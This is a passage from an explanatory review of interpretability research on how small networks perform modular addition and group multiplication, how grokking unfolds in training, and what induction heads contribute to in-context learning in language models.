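Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by inspecting this one network. When they retrained it from four other random starting points, it used the same algorithm each time, with three or four key frequencies. One run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it, as before.

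The sum of cosines fit less well in some of their other experiments. It explained 64 per cent of the variance in the logits for a network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, and 71 to 74 per cent for networks trained with mild dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. The embeddings of the dropout networks were also not concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues still count all of these as variants of the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues later showed that fairly small changes to the architecture can produce a different algorithm.

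The frequencies a network ends up using appear to depend on chance differences in its starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicted that Fourier features would appear one at a time in a simple two-layer network, but still described their emergence as lacking a precise theoretical explanation. He, Wang and colleagues gave a more detailed answer in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which also studied two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron starts training with a little of every frequency. They proved that the frequencies then compete within the neuron, and that the one with the largest initial size and the best initial match between the neuron's input and output weights wins.

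### What the 2023 analysis left approximate

Some parts of the network don't fit the account closely. Seventy-nine neurons fall short of the 85 per cent threshold, and the embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts hardly use. About 5 per cent of the variance in the logits is also unexplained, although the ablations suggest that the network performs better without it.

A more serious gap is that the formulas for the neurons describe the MLP layer's output but don't explain why ReLU neurons produce it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2023 analysis treated this layer as a black box. The only way to confirm what it did was to run it on every input.

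The calculation is easier to follow with neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Squaring a sum produces a product, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². Pearce and colleagues analysed a network in which a neuron with phase φ receives cos(*wa* − φ) + cos(*wb* − φ), squares it, and adds the result to the logit for *c* with a weight of cos(*wc* − 2φ). Its contribution is proportional to

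½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + cos(wc − 2φ) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) − 4φ)

The first term is the Clock algorithm's score, and it doesn't contain φ, so every neuron contributes it equally. The other two are errors that vary with φ. If the phases of at least five neurons are evenly spaced around the circle, the errors cancel exactly, leaving the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. That factor is the same for every *c*, so it usually leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, but it can make the margin between them very small.

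With ReLU, the cancellation is only approximate, but it can still be good enough. Pearce and colleagues supplied a ready-made circular embedding and trained a network with five ReLU neurons that adds modulo 67 with perfect accuracy. In a study by He and colleagues, larger ReLU networks trained on all 529 sums modulo 23 had the same arrangement. Within each frequency, the neurons had nearly equal strengths and evenly spread phases. The researchers compare the result to a majority vote, in which each neuron's output is noisy and the noise cancels out.

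Yip and colleagues explained the ReLU case as numerical integration, the school method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron acts as one rectangle. As the number of neurons grows, their sum approaches

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. In their main network, which adds modulo 59, the sum over real neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They could also calculate an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without trying every input, but it was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent. Of 151 networks they trained, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched, as the explanation requires.

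These results explain much of how ReLU neurons can multiply waves, but they don't complete the analysis of the original network. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention shares at one half, which removes the multiplication that two of the original heads perform. Pearce and colleagues used networks with no attention, as did He and colleagues. None of the three accounts covers the input to the original MLP layer, which is a mixture of plain waves and products that the heads have partly computed.

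### Why the task allowed such a complete analysis

The numbers modulo 113 form a cyclic group, meaning that repeatedly adding 1 visits every number and returns to the start. Fourier waves suit this structure unusually well because adding a fixed number to *a* shifts a wave without changing its frequency, so each frequency can be studied separately. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a generalised form of modular addition. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and the phase of its output weights matched the sum of its two input phases. The method thus depends on the structure of the group, not on anything special about 113. Mathematicians had therefore worked out the right way to describe the network's activations long before anyone trained the network. Researchers have no such description to start from for most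 of what a language model does.

The network was also easier to analyze because it performs only one operation and gives its answer at only one position. Any structure that Nanda and colleagues found in a neuron was likely to relate to addition, which is not true of polysemantic neurons in a language model. Even so, the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and they thought larger models would require automated methods.

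The Fourier transforms cover every possible input, so the percentages of variance explained are exact for the whole task rather than estimates from a sample. Because the number of inputs is small, researchers could also verify what the MLP layer did without understanding how. Yip and colleagues note that checking every input becomes infeasible as the input space grows, and they don't consider an explanation that depends on such checking to compress the layer at all.

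## Checking whether other networks solve the task the same way

Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different starting points, and all five used the Clock, but they shared one architecture and one task. If the mechanism depends on the architecture, a researcher looking for the Clock in a language model may be looking for the wrong thing.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains why it matters whether the universality hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. If this is true, lessons from small networks should carry over to large ones; if not, researchers would do better to develop automated methods that work on large models directly. In the strong version, every network learns the same features and circuits, while in the weak version networks share only general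 principles and the details vary from run to run.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, and its behaviour resembled the Clock. The other had constant attention, which gives *a* and *b* the same weight whatever their values, so its heads could not multiply. It still solved the task, using a method they named the Pizza algorithm.

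The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between two of them instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1, which is 10 + 3 modulo 12. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

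In general, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so its direction contains half the angle the network needs. ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately. Two of them can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. The logits for a candidate *c* are then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

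The extra factor is a weakness because it gives weak scores to pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. When a pair is exactly opposite, the midpoint doesn't identify the sum. On the 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 3 and 9 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 0 and 10. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but it still has nearly opposite ones. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three.

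To move between the two algorithms, they blended the attention patterns:

α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Networks with a low α mostly used the Pizza, and those with a high α mostly used the Clock. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp, and it was at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the MLP layer more than it helps attention, because an attention share is a single number however wide the network is.

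Many networks fitted neither description well. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 per cent of the transformers with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used.

### Whether Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms

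Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two architectures implement the same algorithm. They looked at the inputs to all neurons that share a frequency. In both a Clock and a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed the filled disc that midpoints produce. They conclude that the pure Clock doesn't occur naturally.

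Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own measurements don't support full equivalence between the two architectures. Across hundreds of networks, the architectures differed significantly on every measure, and strongly on one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to distinguish them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks receive a wave in *a* + *b*, which requires multiplication before the MLP layer, as in the modulo 113 network. Pure Clock and pure Pizza seem to be the ends of a range, and a network with ordinary attention can lie between them.

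A good fit to one formula isn't enough to place a network on that range. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that Clock waves explain 81 per cent of the variance in artificial logits made with the Pizza formula, and that Pizza waves explain the same share in logits made with the Clock formula. The 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues measured for their main network is therefore more than a pure Pizza would produce, but the 64 to 74 per cent for some of their other networks doesn't rule out a Pizza. Fitting both formulas together and measuring how much the second one adds is more informative. The second formula adds 19 percentage points for an artificial Pizza, but it added at most 0.12 for the modulo 31 networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.

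### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network takes two rearrangements as input and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

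Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a representation in the group-theory sense, which assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each candidate *c*, it multiplies the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and adds up the diagonal entries to get the trace. If *c* is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle *wa*, and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The Clock is therefore a special case, with one representation for each frequency.

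Every group has a limited list of irreducible representations, those that don't split into smaller ones. S5 has six besides the trivial one. The simplest is the sign representation, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the product's matrix in the standard representation from the neuron activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

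Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the networks learned different sets of representations. Most used the sign and standard representations, some used five-dimensional ones, and none used the six-dimensional one. Networks often learned the standard representation instead of another four-dimensional one that would have performed better for the same total size of weights, so efficiency doesn't fully predict which representations a network learns. They saw this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

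*Math for AI Safety* (2026) lists as an open problem which representations a network learns. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) narrowed the problem for one kind of network. Before training, they calculated which 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional input space the embedding of an S5 network should occupy. The two four-dimensional representations tied, which left two candidate subspaces. After training, a median of 90.5 per cent of the embedding was in one of the two.

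### The dispute over cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the S5 experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the object in place 1 where it is. Its cosets are shifted copies that together cover the whole group. In this example, one coset consists of the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

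One of their example neurons helps detect that last coset. Suppose the rearrangement done first moves the object in place 5 to place *i*, and the other moves the object in place *j* to place 1. The combination moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if *i* = *j*. The neuron adds two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for *i* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value for *j* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

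The sum is zero exactly when *i* = *j*. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If both neurons output zero, the result is in the coset. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and knowing which of them hold identifies the rearrangement.

The logits cannot show which account is right. For the standard representation, the trace for a candidate *c* equals the number of objects that *c* puts in the right place, minus 1. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore rank the candidates in the same order as one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices.

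Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the intermediate steps in 128 networks. If the neurons check whether two values cancel, reversing the sign of both inputs should not reduce accuracy, but reversing only one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100 per cent with both signs reversed and 0 with one reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which performs the function of both neurons in a pair, reduced the loss even though the networks had not trained with it. Matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this improvement. They found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation.

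Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. Each matrix of the standard representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input weights give the position of one of these vectors, after the matrix moves it, along a fixed direction. Each weight is a linear function of the matrix entries, as the representation account requires, and takes only five values, one for each coset. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) explains more generally that a full matrix can distinguish elements that the position of a single vector cannot, because the vector only identifies a coset.

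Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make a faster check possible. The program based on their own explanation was three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their S5 networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. For the other 55 per cent of networks, either their own explanation was too incomplete or the calculation was too cautious to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy.

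### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Cosets can also describe modular addition. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders for those numbers determine the answer. To add 7 and 11 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. Modulo 3, the sum is 1 + 2 = 0, so the answer is one of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Modulo 5, the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, so the answer is one of 3, 8 and 13. These sets are cosets, and the answer is 3, the only number in both.

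A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks then use approximate cosets rather than exact ones. They compare a neuron of frequency 11 for the moduli 66 and 67. With modulus 66, the neuron's wave repeats every six numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 all get the value 1 and form part of an exact coset. With modulus 67, the same numbers get 1, 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96. They are no longer equivalent, but they are still close together on the neuron's circle, so its output is almost the same for each.

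Each frequency narrows the answer to such a group of neighbours, and several frequencies together identify the exact answer, as in the earlier example of 50 + 80. McCracken and colleagues count the Clock and the Pizza as two ways to carry out this plan, because both produce neurons of this form in the first MLP layer.

They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear margin between the right answer and every other grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies have at least a 90 per cent chance of giving a margin of more than a tenth of the maximum score. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five. In trained networks with a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. The exception, which they cannot explain, is that networks with a single hidden layer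 and no learned embedding use every available frequency.

### Multiplication after a change of labels

A mechanism can also look different because researchers describe it in unsuitable terms. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that trained networks used all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) showed that the apparent messiness came from the order of the numbers.

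Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. A number's exponent is called its discrete logarithm. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and get 3⁵ = 5, which is 12 modulo 7. If a network adds exponents with the Clock algorithm, its waves will be regular when we list the numbers by exponent but look like noise when we list them in the usual order.

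Nguyen trained the architecture of Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no dominant frequency, and none of the 512 neurons specialised in a single frequency. After the numbers were reordered, the embedding had four key frequencies, and 496 neurons specialised. A measure of concentration, from 0 (evenly spread) to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. The pattern appeared for ten primes and in about 80 per cent of random seeds for modulus 113. The evidence comes from the form of the embedding and activations, without ablations, so it is stronger for a shared representation than for a shared computation.

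The task determines the new order except for the choice of which number to take powers of, and a different choice only renames the frequencies. This matters because arbitrary relabelling could in principle make almost any data look tidy.

### Low-dimensional cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compares networks without assuming in advance which algorithm they use. Schiffman looks for directions in which the activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the output. These directions form a core if the network still works when only they are kept and fails when they are removed.

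Three transformers that learned to add modulo 53 each had such a core. Schiffman fitted a matrix to describe how the core changes when one input increases by 1. Once the networks generalised, this matrix consisted of rotations, as the circular account predicts, although each network used different frequencies. The number of frequencies also depended on when training stopped. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks approached the maximum of 26 frequencies. Schiffman attributes this growth to weight decay, because many small weights can maintain a given margin with a lower sum of squares than a few large ones.

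The same method found cores in six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. A single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the activation along that direction cut one model's probability for "is" from 51 to 1 per cent and raised its probability for "are" from 6 to 75 per cent. Sentences' positions along this direction correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94. For indirect object identification, cores at two token positions were enough to control the answer in all six models. These results are good evidence that the models use the cores to produce their answers. But Schiffman had to specify each task and output measure in advance, and finding where the relevant information lies doesn't reveal every step of the computation.

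### How much a shared description rules out

Whether a mechanism counts as universal depends on the level at which we describe it.

| Claim about networks that add modulo *n* | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| They use the same frequencies | No, the frequencies change with the seed |
| They multiply the waves in the same way | Only in part, since attention and width make a difference |
| They place numbers on circles | Often, but many of Zhong and colleagues' networks failed a strict test |
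| Their neurons respond to approximate cosets | Yes, across the architectures McCracken and colleagues tested |

Searching a language model for circular representations of numbers is more promising than searching it for frequency 14, which would make little sense. But finding circular representations wouldn't show whether the model uses the Clock, the Pizza or something else.

A description loose enough to fit any network can't show that networks solve a task the same way. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on its size, so it can include half the numbers or even all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron with a simple wave as its input is active on an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets adds no evidence once researchers have found the waves. Shared cores can be similarly unsurprising. Schiffman's simplest example is a task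 with four possible states, where each state alone determines the probabilities of the next. Any network that keeps only the current state, and keeps all four distinct, will have a core of at most three dimensions that closely matches the core of every other such network.

A broad description is still useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be false. One such prediction is that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically. Another is that networks favour exact cosets when the modulus allows them, and McCracken and colleagues found this preference for modulus 66. Their proposal that approximate cosets appear in every group is still a conjecture, because it rests on modular addition and permutations, and they tested none of the groups in between. Wu and colleagues' accuracy guarantees are a stricter check, because an explanation that fits any network cannot guarantee that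 a particular one gives the right answers.

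## Sudden learning in small models and in language model training

Once researchers know how a trained network works, they can examine copies saved during training to find out when each part of the mechanism appeared. This is especially useful for studying grokking.

In the first report of grokking, Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible questions. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all the training questions correctly. Its accuracy on the held-back half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to get close to 100 per cent. The loss on the held-back questions rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which would normally lead a researcher to stop training, and then began to fall again.

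Accuracy alone can't show what happened during the long delay. The network might have changed at random until it reached a general method, or it might have built one gradually while something kept the progress from showing up in its accuracy.

### Following the Clock algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities because they knew their network adds modulo 113 with the Clock algorithm, using five key frequencies. They turned two of their ablations into progress measures, quantities that change steadily before a sudden improvement and are causally linked to it.

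Restricted loss measures how well the Clock works by itself. Nanda and colleagues wrote the network's logits as a sum of waves, deleted everything except a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies, and calculated the loss of what remained. Excluded loss measures how well the network does without the Clock. They deleted only the key frequencies and calculated the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so the deletion should raise the loss only a little if the network relies on memory, but a lot if it relies on the Clock.

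The two measures and the sum of the squared weights divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and in this experiment each epoch is one training step.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
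| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses are both flat, but the rising excluded loss shows that the network increasingly uses the Clock for sums it had already memorised. The squared weights fall smoothly in this phase and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases.

Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because, until then, the memorising weights add noise to the logits for sums the network has not seen. Suppose that for one such sum the Clock puts the right answer 5 points above a rival, but leftover memorising weights add 8 points to the rival, so the network gets the sum wrong. If weight decay shrinks the leftover contribution to 2 points, the right answer wins by 3, although the Clock hasn't changed. Nanda and colleagues checked this by keeping only the key frequencies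 in the logits of partly trained networks. Accuracy improved, so these networks could already generalise when the noise was removed.

The four networks retrained from other starting points went through the same phases. All four had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

These results are evidence against the idea that the network finds its solution suddenly by chance, at least in this task. The measures are much less useful for forecasting, partly because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead calculate the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest, but this still assumes that the network will use waves. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

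### Why the network gives up its memorised answers

Weight decay favours whichever method reaches a given training loss with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights with each additional example, while the Clock needs weights of about the same size however many sums it has to solve. With enough examples, the Clock therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does.

Nanda and colleagues' other experiments mostly fit this account. Networks trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the sums modulo 113 grokked, those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised straight away, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Networks trained on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 53, about 840 examples, generalised only after the researchers raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. But the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Networks trained on 10 per cent of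 the sums modulo 401, about 16,000 examples, never generalised, although a network adding modulo 113 needs fewer than 4,000.

Without regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions), such as weight decay, the networks did not grok. Their excluded loss didn't rise either, so they seem never to have started building the Clock. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the Clock needs to spread it over many.

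This conflicts with the original report, in which Power and colleagues' network generalised on division without weight decay during a million-step run. They turned weight decay off to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In other experiments, they found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed compared with most alternatives. One possible explanation for the conflict is that the optimiser itself supplied some regularisation. Thilak and colleagues described "slingshots", bursts of instability in adaptive optimisers that coincide with grokking in runs without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues accept that slingshots may act as a hidden regulariser, but many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots. Their main run also lasted only 40,000 steps, so the absence of grokking may partly reflect shorter training.

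Other explanations don't depend on a particular algorithm. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between training loss and test loss. Networks with large weights can fit the training data perfectly and still do badly on new data, so a network that reaches such a solution first needs more training before it generalises. The paper also reports grokking on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only with a somewhat unusual training set-up, and the effect was weaker than on algorithmic tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time a network needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise.

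*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes the closest match to the cleanup phase, a mathematical model in which a simple network has to find one useful feature among irrelevant ones. Even when the network has nearly the right weight on the useful feature, leftover weight on the others can delay good test accuracy or prevent it. The length of the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, the regularisation and the amount of data relative to the number of dimensions. Grokking can occur without weight decay, so regularisation isn't a general requirement for it, although it was essential in Nanda and colleagues' networks.

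### How two attention heads continue a repeated sequence

A year before the modular addition work, researchers had already followed a mechanism from a toy model into the training of much larger ones. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text. It depends on another head in an earlier layer. Take the tokens

4 9 2 7 4

where the best guess for the next token is 9, because 9 followed 4 last time.

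The earlier head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at 9 then contains the information that the previous token was 4. At the final 4, the induction head's query matches keys containing that information, so most of its attention goes to 9. It copies that token, raising the logit for 9. A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, because the key at 9 has to include information that an earlier layer has moved there.

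Elhage and colleagues discovered this circuit in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and described it in 2021 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In the model they examined most closely, a single first-layer head supplied information about previous tokens to several induction heads. They tested the explanation on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported the explanation, since the relevant matrices matched identical tokens and copied the attended token.

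### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict the end of a long text better than its beginning, because they can use what came earlier. This improvement is one meaning of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and asked whether induction heads produce most of it. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion weights.

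In every model with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the abrupt rise.

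The predictions changed as one would expect if the models had begun to copy earlier text. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning could still appear together because of a common cause. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine heads from different layers, with induction heads as only one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Barez and colleagues point out that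 ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage, so experiments on training are needed to show that the head's formation caused the ability.

Olsson and colleagues also carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, but none in their full-scale models. They graded their evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
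|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models they had only about 15 snapshots of training, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. They also had to identify induction heads by behaviour on repeated random tokens, because they couldn't reverse-engineer heads in models with MLP layers, and different computations can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2 they saw signs of a second method, in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

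Some attention heads in large models did more than copy. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. This makes it plausible that such heads play a broader role in in-context learning, but we can't tell from a few selected heads how much of it depends on them.

### What later ablations changed

Later researchers did the missing ablations in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse, and removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is causal evidence that induction heads contribute to copying-like tasks, but it doesn't show that attention alone performs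 them. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that ablating the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

The broader claim about in-context learning has held up less well. In-context learning also refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples share. They ablated both kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

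Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with those heads excluded. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function vector heads still hurt it badly. In their smallest model the two types mattered about equally, so an experiment on that model alone would have been misleading about large ones. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed with size.

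The two mechanisms are still related. Many function vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more abstract function vector mechanism easier to learn.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) finds that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives that, in a simplified transformer, the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the context length.

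Induction heads are therefore a strong case of transfer, since researchers found them in a toy model, recognised them in much larger ones and showed that those models use them. But the conclusion that they are the main source of in-context learning in every sense of the term did not hold in the larger models.

### Looking for grokking in language models

Some experiments study grokking on tasks closer to language, without using a real language model. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic reasoning problems that require combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. The networks generalised only long after they had fitted their training data. This extends grokking to multi-step reasoning, but the data were still artificial and the training still repetitive.

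During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text, usually going through it about once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking at this stage, using ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss became and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

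Li and colleagues found no moment at which the whole model switched from memorising to generalising. They then grouped passages by when the model memorised them and paired each group with similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the paired passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this local grokking.

The sharp rises come partly from the method. Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that time. They also concentrated on questions that the model eventually got right.

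Li and colleagues' evidence about the inside of the model comes from its routing. Each layer of OLMoE has many MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss on a set of passages levelled off, the routes that different passages took through the experts became more alike. The difference between routes had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy. But the correlations come from at most ten copies of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. Li and colleagues didn't alter the routes to see whether accuracy changed.

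Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the earlier study's fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern, and that the study had no held-back examples of the same task. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Muckatira and colleagues separated the pairs whose key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text from the rest.

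For five of the six grammatical patterns that met the selection criteria, the models with 60 million weights reached 80 per cent accuracy on the phrases in the training text 100 to 900 steps before they did so on the other phrases. Splitting the phrases at random into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce this delay.

Exposure to the exact phrase may not be the cause. Phrases that occur in the text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random splits don't control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as exposed if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, so the model may have reached 80 per cent before it had seen some of them. They note that a model may have seen the same grammatical rule thousands of times without seeing a particular phrase.

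### Sudden learning without repeated data

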